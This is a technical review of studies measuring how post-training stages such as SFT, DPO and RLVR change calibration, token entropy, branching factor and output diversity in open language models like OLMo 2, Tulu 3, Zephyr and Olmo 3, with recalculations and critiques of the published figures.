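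Fine-tuning on the answers worked better, especially on new questions. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter, which should produce calibration according to Nakkiran and colleagues. The same method reduced the ECE of the Tulu 3 8B DPO checkpoint from 0.1953 to 0.0239 on the familiar datasets and from 0.1212 to 0.0688 on the new one. Training on the questions as well as the answers raised OLMo 2's accuracy on the familiar datasets to 85.1%, but left its ECE higher. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for calibration error to this version because they expect a trade-off between accuracy and calibration once accuracy passes a certain level.

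Recalibration did not obviously undo the benefits of DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the recalibrated OLMo 2 won 62% of direct comparisons with the DPO checkpoint, although it won slightly fewer comparisons against GPT-4o than the DPO checkpoint did (22.9% versus 24.2%).

Xiao and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to what they call preference collapse. After DPO, a model favours the preferred kind of answer more strongly than people do, and this tendency may carry over to the letters of a multiple-choice question. This account is plausible and matches the worked example of DPO above. The OLMo 2 figures cannot confirm it, because they start at the DPO checkpoint and do not show how much of the 0.1555 was already present after SFT.

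### The missing calibration scores

No published study appears to report ECE or a Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) for every stage of an openly released model's training, from base to RLVR. Xiao and colleagues plot ECE for the base, SFT and DPO stages of Tulu 3 8B, and Nakkiran and colleagues do the same for Mistral-7B and two models derived from it. Neither study includes a reinforcement learning stage. Huang and colleagues include RLVR but report high-confidence errors and entropy instead of ECE.

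The evidence is therefore weakest for RLVR. High-confidence errors rose by 37% at that stage of Tulu 3, from 621 to 852, but the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong rose by only two percentage points. The GRPO experiment on Qwen3 does not strengthen the evidence, because its starting model was already poorly calibrated. A direct test would give all four Tulu 3 checkpoints the same multiple-choice questions and measure confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, which avoids the problems of answer length and wording. The base model would need worked examples to answer in the right format, and giving the other checkpoints the same examples would keep the prompts comparable.

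## Entropy and variety of open-ended text on the OLMo 2 checkpoints

A request for a story has no correct answer and no known correct distribution of answers, but researchers can still compare how varied each checkpoint's output is. One study of OLMo 2 measures token entropy during generation, and another measures variety among finished answers. At 7B, both find the largest drop at SFT and a smaller one at DPO. At 13B, token entropy drops more at DPO than at SFT. The study of finished answers covers only the 7B model.

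### Estimating the branching factor

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. The name comes from picturing text generation as a path down a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens. For example, a 500-token story with 400 nats of entropy averages 0.8 nats per token, so its branching factor is exp(0.8), equivalent to choosing among about 2.2 equally likely tokens at every step.

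Computing the entropy of long answers exactly would require summing over every possible text, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 answers per prompt and estimate the entropy per token from each. For short answers, they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step and average over the steps. To save memory on long ones, they instead average −log p over the sampled tokens, where p is each token's probability. The expected value of −log p at any step is the entropy at that step, so the two methods differ only by random errors that average out over a long text. In their tests, these errors became small after about 20 tokens. For each prompt, they average the 50 estimates and take the exponential, then they average the results over prompts.

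Yang and colleagues sample at temperature 1, but at each step they keep only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9, and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.3, and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The full distribution has a branching factor of 4.9, but truncation leaves only the first two tokens and lowers it to 1.9. If base models have more probability in this tail of unlikely tokens than post-trained models do, the published figures understate how much SFT narrows the full distribution.

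### Branching factor by stage

Yang and colleagues gave the OLMo 2 checkpoints 11 human-written story plots and let each model write up to 1,024 tokens. At 7B, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. At 13B, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. The study did not include the RLVR checkpoints.

The paper does not define what the percentages are a share of. They cannot be shares of the total fall, because they add up to 62.8% at 7B and 40.5% at 13B. The DPO figure could be relative to the SFT checkpoint or to the base model, which gives different totals:

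| Model | DPO figure relative to | Left after SFT | Left after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT checkpoint | 57.7% | 45.9% |
| 7B | base model | 57.7% | 37.2% |
| 13B | SFT checkpoint | 85.1% | 63.3% |
| 13B | base model | 85.1% | 59.5% |

Either way, DPO removes less of the base model's branching factor than SFT at 7B (11.8 or 20.5 percentage points, against 42.3) and more at 13B (21.8 or 25.6 points, against 14.9). We can calculate the change in entropy from the SFT percentages without knowing the starting values. A 42.3% fall in the branching factor lowers entropy by about 0.55 nats per token, and a 14.9% fall lowers it by about 0.16 nats.

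The reason the order differs between the two sizes is unclear. The amount of data is an unlikely cause, because both models had the same number of SFT prompts and their DPO sets differ in size by only about 3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect of a stage depends on the recipe and the size of the model. The difference could also come from imprecise estimates. Fifty samples per plot measure each plot fairly well, but there are only 11 plots, and a few unusual ones could change the percentages considerably.

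Post-training reduced the branching factor less in OLMo 2 than in the other families in the study. In the Llama models, it typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 over a whole answer, and by up to 10 at the beginning, from about 12 to 1.2. Results from OLMo 2 may therefore understate how much post-training narrows the output of other models.

### How the branching factor changes within an answer

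The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again. Since the weights had not changed, the fall must come from the model conditioning on more and more of its own text. Post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

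Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the entropy of base models rises above their log loss in longer generations. Both findings can be true, because Cao and colleagues compared entropy with the loss on human text, which can fall as the context grows. Truncated sampling also removes the unlikely tokens that could start a run of errors.

A checkpoint that writes longer stories will therefore tend to have a lower average branching factor, even if its distribution at each position is unchanged. For OLMo 2, Yang and colleagues also compared the base and DPO checkpoints position by position. The DPO checkpoints still had the lower branching factor, so story length can't explain the whole difference.

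They suggest that post-training mostly steers the model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model would also have continued predictably. They tested this by having the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, with the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplying a word wherever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor fell quickly on general instructions and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. This fits Samanta and colleagues' finding that the random-number distribution after SFT resembles one that the base model already produces after some openings. The test is weaker than it looks because the smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, which may itself lower the measured entropy.

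### PPO and iterative DPO

Yang and colleagues repeated the story test on checkpoints from a second pipeline, which the open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF released. These checkpoints include an SFT model and versions trained further with DPO, PPO or iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, developers repeatedly collect preferences on the current model's answers and train the model on those preferences.

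The branching factor fell 42%, from 4.05 for the base model to 2.35 after SFT. DPO and PPO each brought it down to 2.17, only 8% below the SFT model. The paper describes the large SFT effect as consistent with OLMo 2, but this is true only of the 7B model. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect.

DPO and PPO ended at the same value in this pipeline, where they are alternatives that follow the same SFT stage. In Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, reinforcement learning always comes after DPO, and this result suggests that the small changes at that last stage are partly due to its coming after DPO. However, PPO in this pipeline optimises for preferences, so the result may not carry over to rewards from an automatic check.

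Iterative DPO kept more of the SFT model's breadth than DPO or PPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeatedly training on fresh answers, with an updated reference model, exposes the model to solutions that a fixed dataset leaves out. They call DPO and PPO offline methods, but PPO also trains on fresh answers from the current model, so fresh answers alone can't explain the difference.

Updating the reference model doesn't obviously explain iterative DPO's advantage either. In theory, each round of DPO multiplies the reference distribution by exp(r/β). If the reward r stays the same, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k, which usually concentrates the distribution more. The preferences may have changed between rounds, or the runs may have differed in data or learning rate. Each method was run only once, so the advantage is tentative and worth following up.

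### Scoring variety by how surprising the last answer is

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures variety across finished answers, using a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, to score the answers of every checkpoint. When a checkpoint keeps giving the same answer, the scoring model can predict the last answer well with the others in its context, but the others help little if the answers have nothing in common.

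The score takes four steps:

1. Place the prompt and all the answers one after another, with labels such as "Response A" and "Response B", and run the scoring model over the whole text.
2. Add up −log₂ p over the tokens of the last answer and divide by the answer's length in bytes. (An unaccented English letter takes one byte.) Repeat this with the answers in different random orders and average the results. This is the remaining surprise, a.
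3. Run the scoring model on each answer separately, with only the prompt before it. The average surprise per byte is h, and the coherence is C = 2^(−h).
4. Multiply the two: D = C × a.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the units independent of the scoring model's tokenizer. The coherence term is needed because random characters would otherwise get the highest score, since they remain surprising no matter how many examples precede them.

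Consider three invented sets of three answers, each 100 bytes long. In the first two sets, the scoring model needs 80 bits to encode an answer on its own, or 0.8 bits per byte:

| Set of answers | Surprise alone, h | Surprise after the others, a | Coherence, C | Score, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One story in three wordings | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.574 | 0.115 |
| Three different stories | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.574 | 0.402 |
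| Random characters | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.008 | 0.053 |

As long as the other answers do not make the last one harder to predict on average, a is at most h, so D is at most h × 2^(−h), which peaks at 0.531 when h is about 1.44 bits per byte. When h is below that value, the score also falls as each answer becomes more predictable by itself. Answers that share nothing score 0.522 if their surprise is 1.2 bits per byte, but only 0.303 if it is 0.4. A checkpoint that writes plainer prose can therefore score lower even if its answers are no more alike.

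Khoriaty and colleagues tested the measure on sets of 20 short texts about rain, written in up to ten formats such as haiku, recipe and computer code. The remaining surprise rose steadily from 9.3 bits per text with one format to 77.8 with ten. They also tested the measure on sets of human-written answers with known high or low diversity. The best cut-off on the score sorted 84.6% of these sets correctly in the most favourable task. A measure based on sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, sorted 89.7% correctly.

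A test on artificial sets of ten texts was less reassuring. A set that mixed coherent and garbled texts scored highest, at 0.41. A set with several kinds of garbled text scored 0.29, and one with several kinds of coherent text scored only 0.19. If a base model sometimes rambles or drifts off topic, the score may count this as variety.

### The score at each stage of OLMo 2 7B

Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from all four stages of OLMo 2 7B, at temperature 1 and without truncating the distribution. Each answer had at most 100 tokens. The prompts were 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 100 from NoveltyBench, a collection of prompts that allow many different answers. They gave the base model the plain prompt and used the chat template for the other checkpoints.

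Later parts of a text are easier to predict because there is more context, so longer answers have less surprise per byte. To remove this effect, Khoriaty and colleagues cut all 40 answers to each prompt to the length of the shortest one. They dropped prompts whose shortest answer was under 50 bytes. This excluded 111 of the 300 prompts, 50 from AlpacaEval and 61 from NoveltyBench.

The excluded prompts are not a random selection. On AlpacaEval, the base model often caused the exclusion by writing very little. On NoveltyBench, it was usually the SFT model, which gave short answers to questions that needed only a few words. The length-matched results therefore cover few requests for a single name or idea, where repeated answers would be easiest to notice. The mean scores on the remaining prompts were:

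| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | NoveltyBench (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

On AlpacaEval, SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall, DPO for a little over a fifth and RLVR for less than 3%. On NoveltyBench, DPO accounts for more, about a third. The base model's score is close to the measure's maximum of 0.531.

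Part of the fall at SFT could occur because the prose becomes plainer or the model stops rambling. Khoriaty and colleagues also plotted the surprise at each position in the sequence of answers. The later checkpoints' curves lie below the base model's from the second answer on. The paper does not report this for the first answer, where the scoring model has seen only the prompt. This suggests that at least some of the later checkpoints have lower surprise than the base model because their answers resemble one another. Neither problem affects the fall from SFT to DPO as much, since both checkpoints follow instructions and use the same template.

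The results table conflicts with the text on whether SFT scored significantly above DPO on AlpacaEval. Before the experiment, Khoriaty and colleagues registered three predictions: that the base model would score above SFT, SFT above DPO, and the base model above the final checkpoint. The text describes all three differences as statistically significant on both sets of prompts, but the table gives a p-value of 1.0 for SFT against DPO on AlpacaEval, which would mean no evidence for that difference.

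The p-value of 1.0 is almost certainly a misprint. The same row lists an effect size of 0.675, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. With 150 prompts, that puts the mean difference about 8.3 standard errors from zero. The difference between DPO and RLVR on the same prompts has a smaller effect size, 0.227, and a p-value of 0.004. On the full set of prompts with uncut answers, the p-values for all three predictions were below 10⁻¹³.

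The RLVR stage also has a detectable effect on AlpacaEval (p = 0.004), even though it lowers the score by only 0.005. On NoveltyBench, the p-value for the same comparison is 0.028. Khoriaty and colleagues had made no prediction about this stage and did not correct these two values for multiple comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the others.

The score agreed fairly well with a word-based measure and an embedding-based measure on the same answers. Some of this agreement is expected, because the comparison pools all four stages and every measure separates the base model from the rest. Khoriaty and colleagues have published all 12,000 answers, so others can apply different measures to the same text.

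### Comparing the two results at 7B

The branching factor and the surprise score measure different things on different prompts, so it is meaningful that both fell at SFT and again at DPO in the 7B model. Relative to the preceding checkpoint, the surprise score on AlpacaEval fell by 32% at SFT and 13% at DPO. The branching factor on stories fell by 42% at SFT and by 20.5% or 35.5% at DPO, depending on how one reads the published figure. Both studies used a different prompt format for the base model than for the other checkpoints, which could inflate the SFT drop in both measures.

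In the random-choice experiments by Jang and colleagues, SFT and DPO moved OLMo 2 away from the target distribution by almost equal amounts (0.085 and 0.090), so SFT does not cause most of the change on every kind of task. A useful next experiment would apply the surprise score to OLMo 2 13B. If DPO also caused the larger loss across finished answers at that size, the reversed order in the branching factor would be much more convincing.

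### Why token entropy and variety across answers can differ

Suppose a model picks one of ten plots at random with its first word and then writes a fixed 500-token story for that plot. The story's entropy is 2.30 nats and the branching factor is 1.005, but ten samples would contain between six and seven different stories on average. A second model always tells the same story but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 500 positions. Its branching factor is 2, and practically every sample is worded differently, but a reader would find the stories nearly identical.

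The reason is that token entropy adds up all the uncertainty in a text, whatever its consequences. The entropy of a story is the entropy of its plot plus the entropy of its wording once the plot is fixed:

H(story) = H(plot) + H(wording, given the plot)

Because a story has hundreds of tokens, the wording normally accounts for nearly all of a story's total entropy. Post-training could remove most of the variety in plots without visibly changing the branching factor, or it could make the wording more uniform without changing the range of plots.

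Yang and colleagues also note that the branching factor is an average, so it does not show where in a text the choices occur. A two-token text with two equally likely options at each step has a branching factor of 2, and so does one with four equally likely options at the first step and only one at the second.

They also compared the branching factor with a standard word-based diversity measure, the share of short phrases in the samples that are distinct. The correlation was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task. Some of this inconsistency may come from the phrase measure, which changes with answer length. Still, the inconsistency means that a fall in the branching factor on the OLMo 2 checkpoints would not by itself have shown that their stories had become more alike.

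### Token entropy and repeated answers in Zephyr

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured both quantities on the Zephyr sequence, with 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For token entropy, each checkpoint wrote its most likely answer, up to 100 tokens, and Liu averaged the entropy over the tokens. For variety, Liu drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with many of the same pairs of adjacent characters:

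| Checkpoint | Token entropy (nats) | Average number of groups in 10 answers | Questions with only one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 1.175 | 9.28 | 0 (0%) |
| SFT | 1.055 | 8.63 | 3 (1.5%) |
| DPO | 0.776 | 8.01 | 8 (4.0%) |

DPO caused 70% of the fall in token entropy, whereas SFT had the larger effect in OLMo 2 7B. Each stage's effect evidently depends on the recipe, the questions or both. The absolute entropy values are too low because Liu calculated them from only the ten most likely tokens at each step. All three models had also been compressed to 4 bits per weight, which can change their probabilities slightly.

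Huang and colleagues found that SFT lowered the entropy of Zephyr's first token by 37%. In Liu's test, SFT lowered the average entropy over the whole answer by only 10%. The two tests used different questions, but the contrast suggests that SFT narrows how Zephyr begins an answer much more than how it continues. Yang and colleagues likewise found that post-training had its largest effect on the Llama models at the start of an answer.

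In the Zephyr results, variety across answers, measured by the average number of groups, fell proportionally less than token entropy. After DPO, the number of groups was 86% of the base model's, while token entropy was 66%. This does not support Liu's interpretation that DPO preserves token entropy while variety collapses. The collapse Liu describes consists of eight questions out of 200. Liu also attributes the loss of variety to DPO rather than SFT, but the two stages removed almost the same number of groups, 0.65 and 0.62. The base model is close to the maximum of ten groups, so the count may miss some of the variety lost in later training.

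According to the paper, two answers belong to the same group if their similarity is at least 0.4. Raising that threshold can only split groups, so the share of questions with a single group should not rise. Yet in one of Liu's tests on another model, it rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5. Liu may therefore have applied a different rule from the published one. If the rule was the same for all three Zephyr stages, their order is more trustworthy than the exact counts.

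Entropy and variety diverge more clearly in Tulu 3 8B. Liu found an average of 9.46 groups for the base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 after DPO and RLVR combined. Variety rose slightly between SFT and the final checkpoint, while first-token entropy in Huang and colleagues' test fell by almost a third. The final model seems to start its answers more predictably than the SFT model without repeating itself more often.

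Answer length may explain some of the rise in the number of groups. When Liu raised the limit on Qwen3-14B's answers from 40 to 200 tokens, the average number of groups increased from 3.0 to 8.3, because longer answers leave more room for different wording. A measure based on meaning might have shown no rise for Tulu 3.

### Token entropy and answer entropy after RLVR

Reinforcement learning can even move the two quantities in opposite directions, as in the RLVR models of Wu and colleagues whose token entropy rose while their answer entropy fell. The equation for stories shows how, with the final answer in place of the plot. Suppose a model writes 100-token solutions with an average entropy of 0.1 nats per token, and gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The total entropy of a solution is 10 nats, of which the final answer contributes 0.67. After RLVR, the average might rise to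 0.2 nats per token because the model tries more approaches and checks its work in different ways. If 95% of its solutions now reach the same answer, the total entropy has doubled to 20 nats while the answer's contribution has fallen to 0.20.

This outcome is plausible because the reward depends only on whether the final answer passes an automatic check. Training pushes the model towards answers that pass but does not directly penalise different ways of reaching them. Token entropy can then rise or fall depending on the algorithm, solution length and the strength of any KL penalty, so a rise at the RLVR stage is poor evidence that a model has kept its variety.

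Wu and colleagues also tested which mathematics problems models, including the 1B version of OLMo 2, can solve at all. With 256 attempts per problem, the RLVR model and its reference checkpoint both solved the same 761 of 1,547 problems. The RLVR model alone solved another 83 and the reference alone solved another 104, so the RLVR model solved 21 fewer in total, and the two models differed on 187.

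Chance could explain many of those changes. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in any 256 attempts. Two runs of the same model would then differ on that problem almost half the time. Running the reference checkpoint twice would show how many of the 187 changes to expect without any training.

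## Loss of diversity along three Olmo 3 training lines

OLMo 2 has only one training line, so its checkpoints can't show whether SFT or DPO would have a different effect with other data. Olmo 3 has three lines that start from the same base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of finished answers at every stage of all three lines at 7B. The Think line lost most of its diversity at SFT. The Instruct line lost slightly more in total, but a large part of its loss came at DPO. The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity and most of its errors.

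### Thirteen checkpoints and fifteen tasks

The 13 checkpoints are the base model, three stages of Think, three stages of Instruct and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks include summaries, programs, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks have about 500 prompts. Each checkpoint generated 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, using only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.95.

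Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning text before scoring, so a model that reaches the same final answer by 16 different lines of thought counts as having no diversity.

A temperature of 0.6 sharpens the probabilities of every checkpoint. To see how much this matters, Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1. Its average score on their main measure rose from 0.323 to 0.368. This difference is small compared with the losses from post-training, but they didn't repeat the check on the post-trained checkpoints, so the exact shares lost could differ at a temperature of 1.

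### Four measures and what they miss

The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. It pools the 16 answers to a prompt and divides the number of different n-grams by the number one would expect from random draws:

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams and V is the size of the vocabulary. The published score averages this over n from 1 to 5. Paraphrases count as new material, and the score falls when a single answer repeats itself, even if the 16 answers have nothing in common.

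The main measure of diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of all pairs of answers, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score close to 1. Because embeddings mostly capture topic, two answers that take opposite sides of the same question can score low.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities but turns them into an effective number of different answers. One puts the 16 × 16 similarities in a matrix, divides it by 16, finds its eigenvalues λ and computes

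exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and 16 if they are all unrelated. If eight answers are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated text, the embedding distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If instead all 16 answers differ from one another by 0.53, the embedding distance is the same but the Vendi score is 7.7. Both measures use the same embeddings, so they miss the same differences between answers, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

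The last measure is based on contradictions between answers. A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts the other. The score is 1 minus the average difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions predominate. The classifier compares sentences by position, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated. A model can also score high either by presenting several reasonable opinions or by being inconsistent.

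The measures often disagree. From the base model to the final Think model, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12, but on story prompts the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express similar content in varied words. This is probably part of the explanation, since the embedding distance on story prompts fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But base models often repeat phrases within a long text, especially at low temperatures, which alone could explain the base model's low n-gram score. Raising the base model's temperature to 1 increased its n-gram score to 0.36.

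### Losses at each stage

The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lines end at nearly the same level of diversity. In the Think line, the stages after SFT cause almost no net change, while in the Instruct line DPO removes more than a third of the diversity left after SFT.

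Individual tasks differ widely from the averages. Instruct DPO removed 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of a program, but only 2 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, DPO added 21 points and reinforcement learning then removed 37. GSM8K accounts for more than half of the Instruct line's average loss during reinforcement learning, and the average loss on the other 14 tasks is only about 2 points.

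The small gain in diversity from reinforcement learning in the Think line came mainly from programming and summaries. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that, without a KL penalty, the model could return to kinds of answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. The Instruct line used the same method but didn't regain diversity, which they attribute to its higher diversity before that stage. However, in their figures the two lines were close after DPO, with 34% of the base model's diversity left in Think and 39% in Instruct. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a gain of 4 points could be due to chance.

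### The case for training data as the cause

Think SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the narrower data caused the larger loss. Two similar teachers cover only a small part of the possible answers, and SFT copies that narrow range. This left little variety for DPO to remove in the Think line, and more in the Instruct line.

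The comparison doesn't isolate the data, because Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. The −38 in the table is the combined result of two rounds of SFT. Measured from its actual starting point, the Instruct line runs as follows:

| Think SFT | Instruct SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| −62 | +24 | −23 | −5 |

So the second round of SFT increased diversity, which is good evidence that SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers. This fits the view that the effect depends on the examples, but the two rounds also started from different models. Retraining an already narrow model might make its answers more varied even if the new examples were not especially varied, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge.

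The datasets also differ in many ways besides the number of sources. The Instruct data have no reasoning traces, include function calls and use different prompts. Instruct SFT recovered 85% of the lost diversity on algebra and 89% on TruthfulQA, but only 12% on stories and 13% on PRISM, a set of questions about contested values. On WildBench and the instruction-following test IFEval, diversity fell further. If more sources were the main cause, one would expect the largest recovery on open-ended requests, where different teachers have the most room to differ. The WildBench and IFEval results also contradict the paper's statement that Think SFT had the larger loss on all 15 tasks.

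Some of the recovered diversity may consist of worse answers. After Instruct SFT, a judge model rated the checkpoint's summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles above the reference summaries in only 20% of comparisons, compared with 97% after Think SFT and 48% for the base model. DPO raised this rate to 95% and cut the embedding distance from 0.223 to 0.075, which is hard to call a loss of useful variety. In mathematics, however, diversity among correct answers recovered too. On algebra, the embedding distance between correct answers was 0.051 after Think SFT and 0.110 after Instruct SFT, close to the base model's 0.119.

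The DPO comparison has the same problem. Both lines drew on the same pool of prompts, but the Instruct line added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Its larger loss of diversity could come from these pairs or from having more diversity left to lose. Training the Think SFT checkpoint on the Instruct pairs would separate the two explanations. For SFT, the cleanest test would be to train the base model directly on each dataset, and then on versions of the Think data with more teachers. Until someone runs these tests, the evidence supports the cautious claim in the paper's discussion that diversity loss varies with the data, but not the abstract's claim that data composition determines the loss.

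Overlap between the training data and the test questions doesn't seem to explain the pattern. About 30% of the text in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, also appears in the Instruct SFT data, and a model that has memorised solutions would give less varied answers. But diversity fell almost as much on PRISM, where Karouzos and colleagues found no overlap.

### Switching off the reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format could make their answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer immediately. They report that diversity didn't recover for any task at any stage, and conclude that the loss comes from the weights rather than the format.

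Their own results contradict this for summaries. The table compares the final Think model with and without reasoning. The quality columns show accuracy for GSM8K and HumanEval, win rate against reference summaries for the three sets of summaries, and win rate against the base model for stories.

| Task | Distance, base | Distance, Think | Distance, reasoning off | Quality, Think | Quality, reasoning off |
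|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 93% | 75% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 | 88% | 56% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% | 93% |

Switching off the reasoning restored 84% of the lost diversity on TL;DR and 69% on CNN/DailyMail. The summaries also became much worse, so the model may just have failed in more varied ways. On the other 12 tasks, the average distance was 0.118 with or without reasoning. For most kinds of prompts, then, a user can't recover the base model's variety by switching off a Think model's reasoning.

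The test has a weakness because Think models had little training in answering without reasoning. On GSM8K, the contradiction score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when reasoning was turned off, but the embedding distance stayed the same. The model apparently gave a wider range of wrong answers in very similar text.

### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied answers, and few users would miss the mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones only. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

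(correct-answer distance, base − correct-answer distance, final) / (total distance, base − total distance, final)

On GSM8K, for example, the total distance fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a loss of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a loss of 0.085. About 70% of the loss therefore comes from correct answers becoming more similar, and the rest from there being fewer errors.

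The shares that Karouzos and colleagues state in their text differ from those that this formula gives when applied to their published averages:

| Task | Narrowing, as stated | Narrowing, from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | 10% (Instruct) |

The differences are modest for most tasks and could come from a different way of averaging, but for MBPP they change the conclusion. The stated 38% is close to the share from removed errors calculated from the averages, so the two shares may have been swapped. A comparison of program structure also points to substantial narrowing on MBPP. On average, two correct programs from the base model differed in 93% of their structural parts, compared with 59% for Think and 69% for Instruct.

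It makes sense that IFEval has the highest share, because an answer there is correct if it meets a formal constraint, such as a minimum word count, whatever else it says. The base model's correct answers were almost as varied as its answers overall, so removing errors could explain very little of the loss of diversity.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. Only 1.6% of the base model's attempts were correct, or about 42 programs out of 2,624. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 14% of the 164 problems at least once, so its diversity among correct answers was measured on a small number of problems. The same model solved 24% of the MBPP problems per attempt, so its failures on HumanEval were probably due more to the format of its replies than to weak programming ability. If so, post-training reduced diversity on HumanEval mainly by teaching the model to reply in the right format.

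The method also has a general bias because it compares the base and final models on different sets of problems. A problem counts towards correct-answer diversity only if the model solved it at least twice, and for a weaker model the problems that qualify are mostly the easier ones. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the method underestimates the base model's variety and therefore the narrowing.

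Karouzos and colleagues also report that Think kept more variety among correct answers than Instruct. This is clearly true only on IFEval, where the distance is 0.187 for Think and 0.155 for Instruct. On algebra, geometry and MBPP, Think's distance is larger by 0.006 or less, and on GSM8K Instruct's is larger, at 0.074 compared with 0.050.

### Majority voting

One practical use of diversity is majority voting, which means sampling many answers to a question and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. It raised Instruct's accuracy from about 80% to 87.6%, and Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Almost every checkpoint solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the base model could already solve most of them, though not reliably.

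Part of the explanation is that a model with 93% accuracy has little room to improve. To remove this effect, Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both solve about 49% of the algebra problems. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model with its reasoning off gained 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also about twice as varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from voting.

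A vote counts only final answers, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, always with the same correct solution, and its errors are spread over many results. With enough samples, voting brings it close to 100%. Another model always solves half of the problems, in many different ways, and always gives the same wrong result on the rest. Voting leaves it at 50%, although its correct solutions are more varied. Voting helps when the right result is the most common one on problems where single attempts often fail. In the algebra comparison, the RL-Zero model solved 79% of the problems at least once and the Think model 68%, which is a more direct reason for the difference.

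Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the base model's from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think's from 8.6% to 6.9%. The most frequent answer to the benchmark's questions is often a common misconception.

### Accuracy of the RL-Zero models

The 93% that RL-Zero kept looks like evidence that reinforcement learning by itself does little damage to diversity. But most of the RL-Zero models also improved little over the base model:

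| Test | Base | RL-Zero (range of six) | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 56% | 50–61% | 93% | 80% |
| IFEval, accuracy | 45% | 46–60% | 79% | 82% |
| Stories, share preferred to base | – | 49–55% | 97% | 97% |

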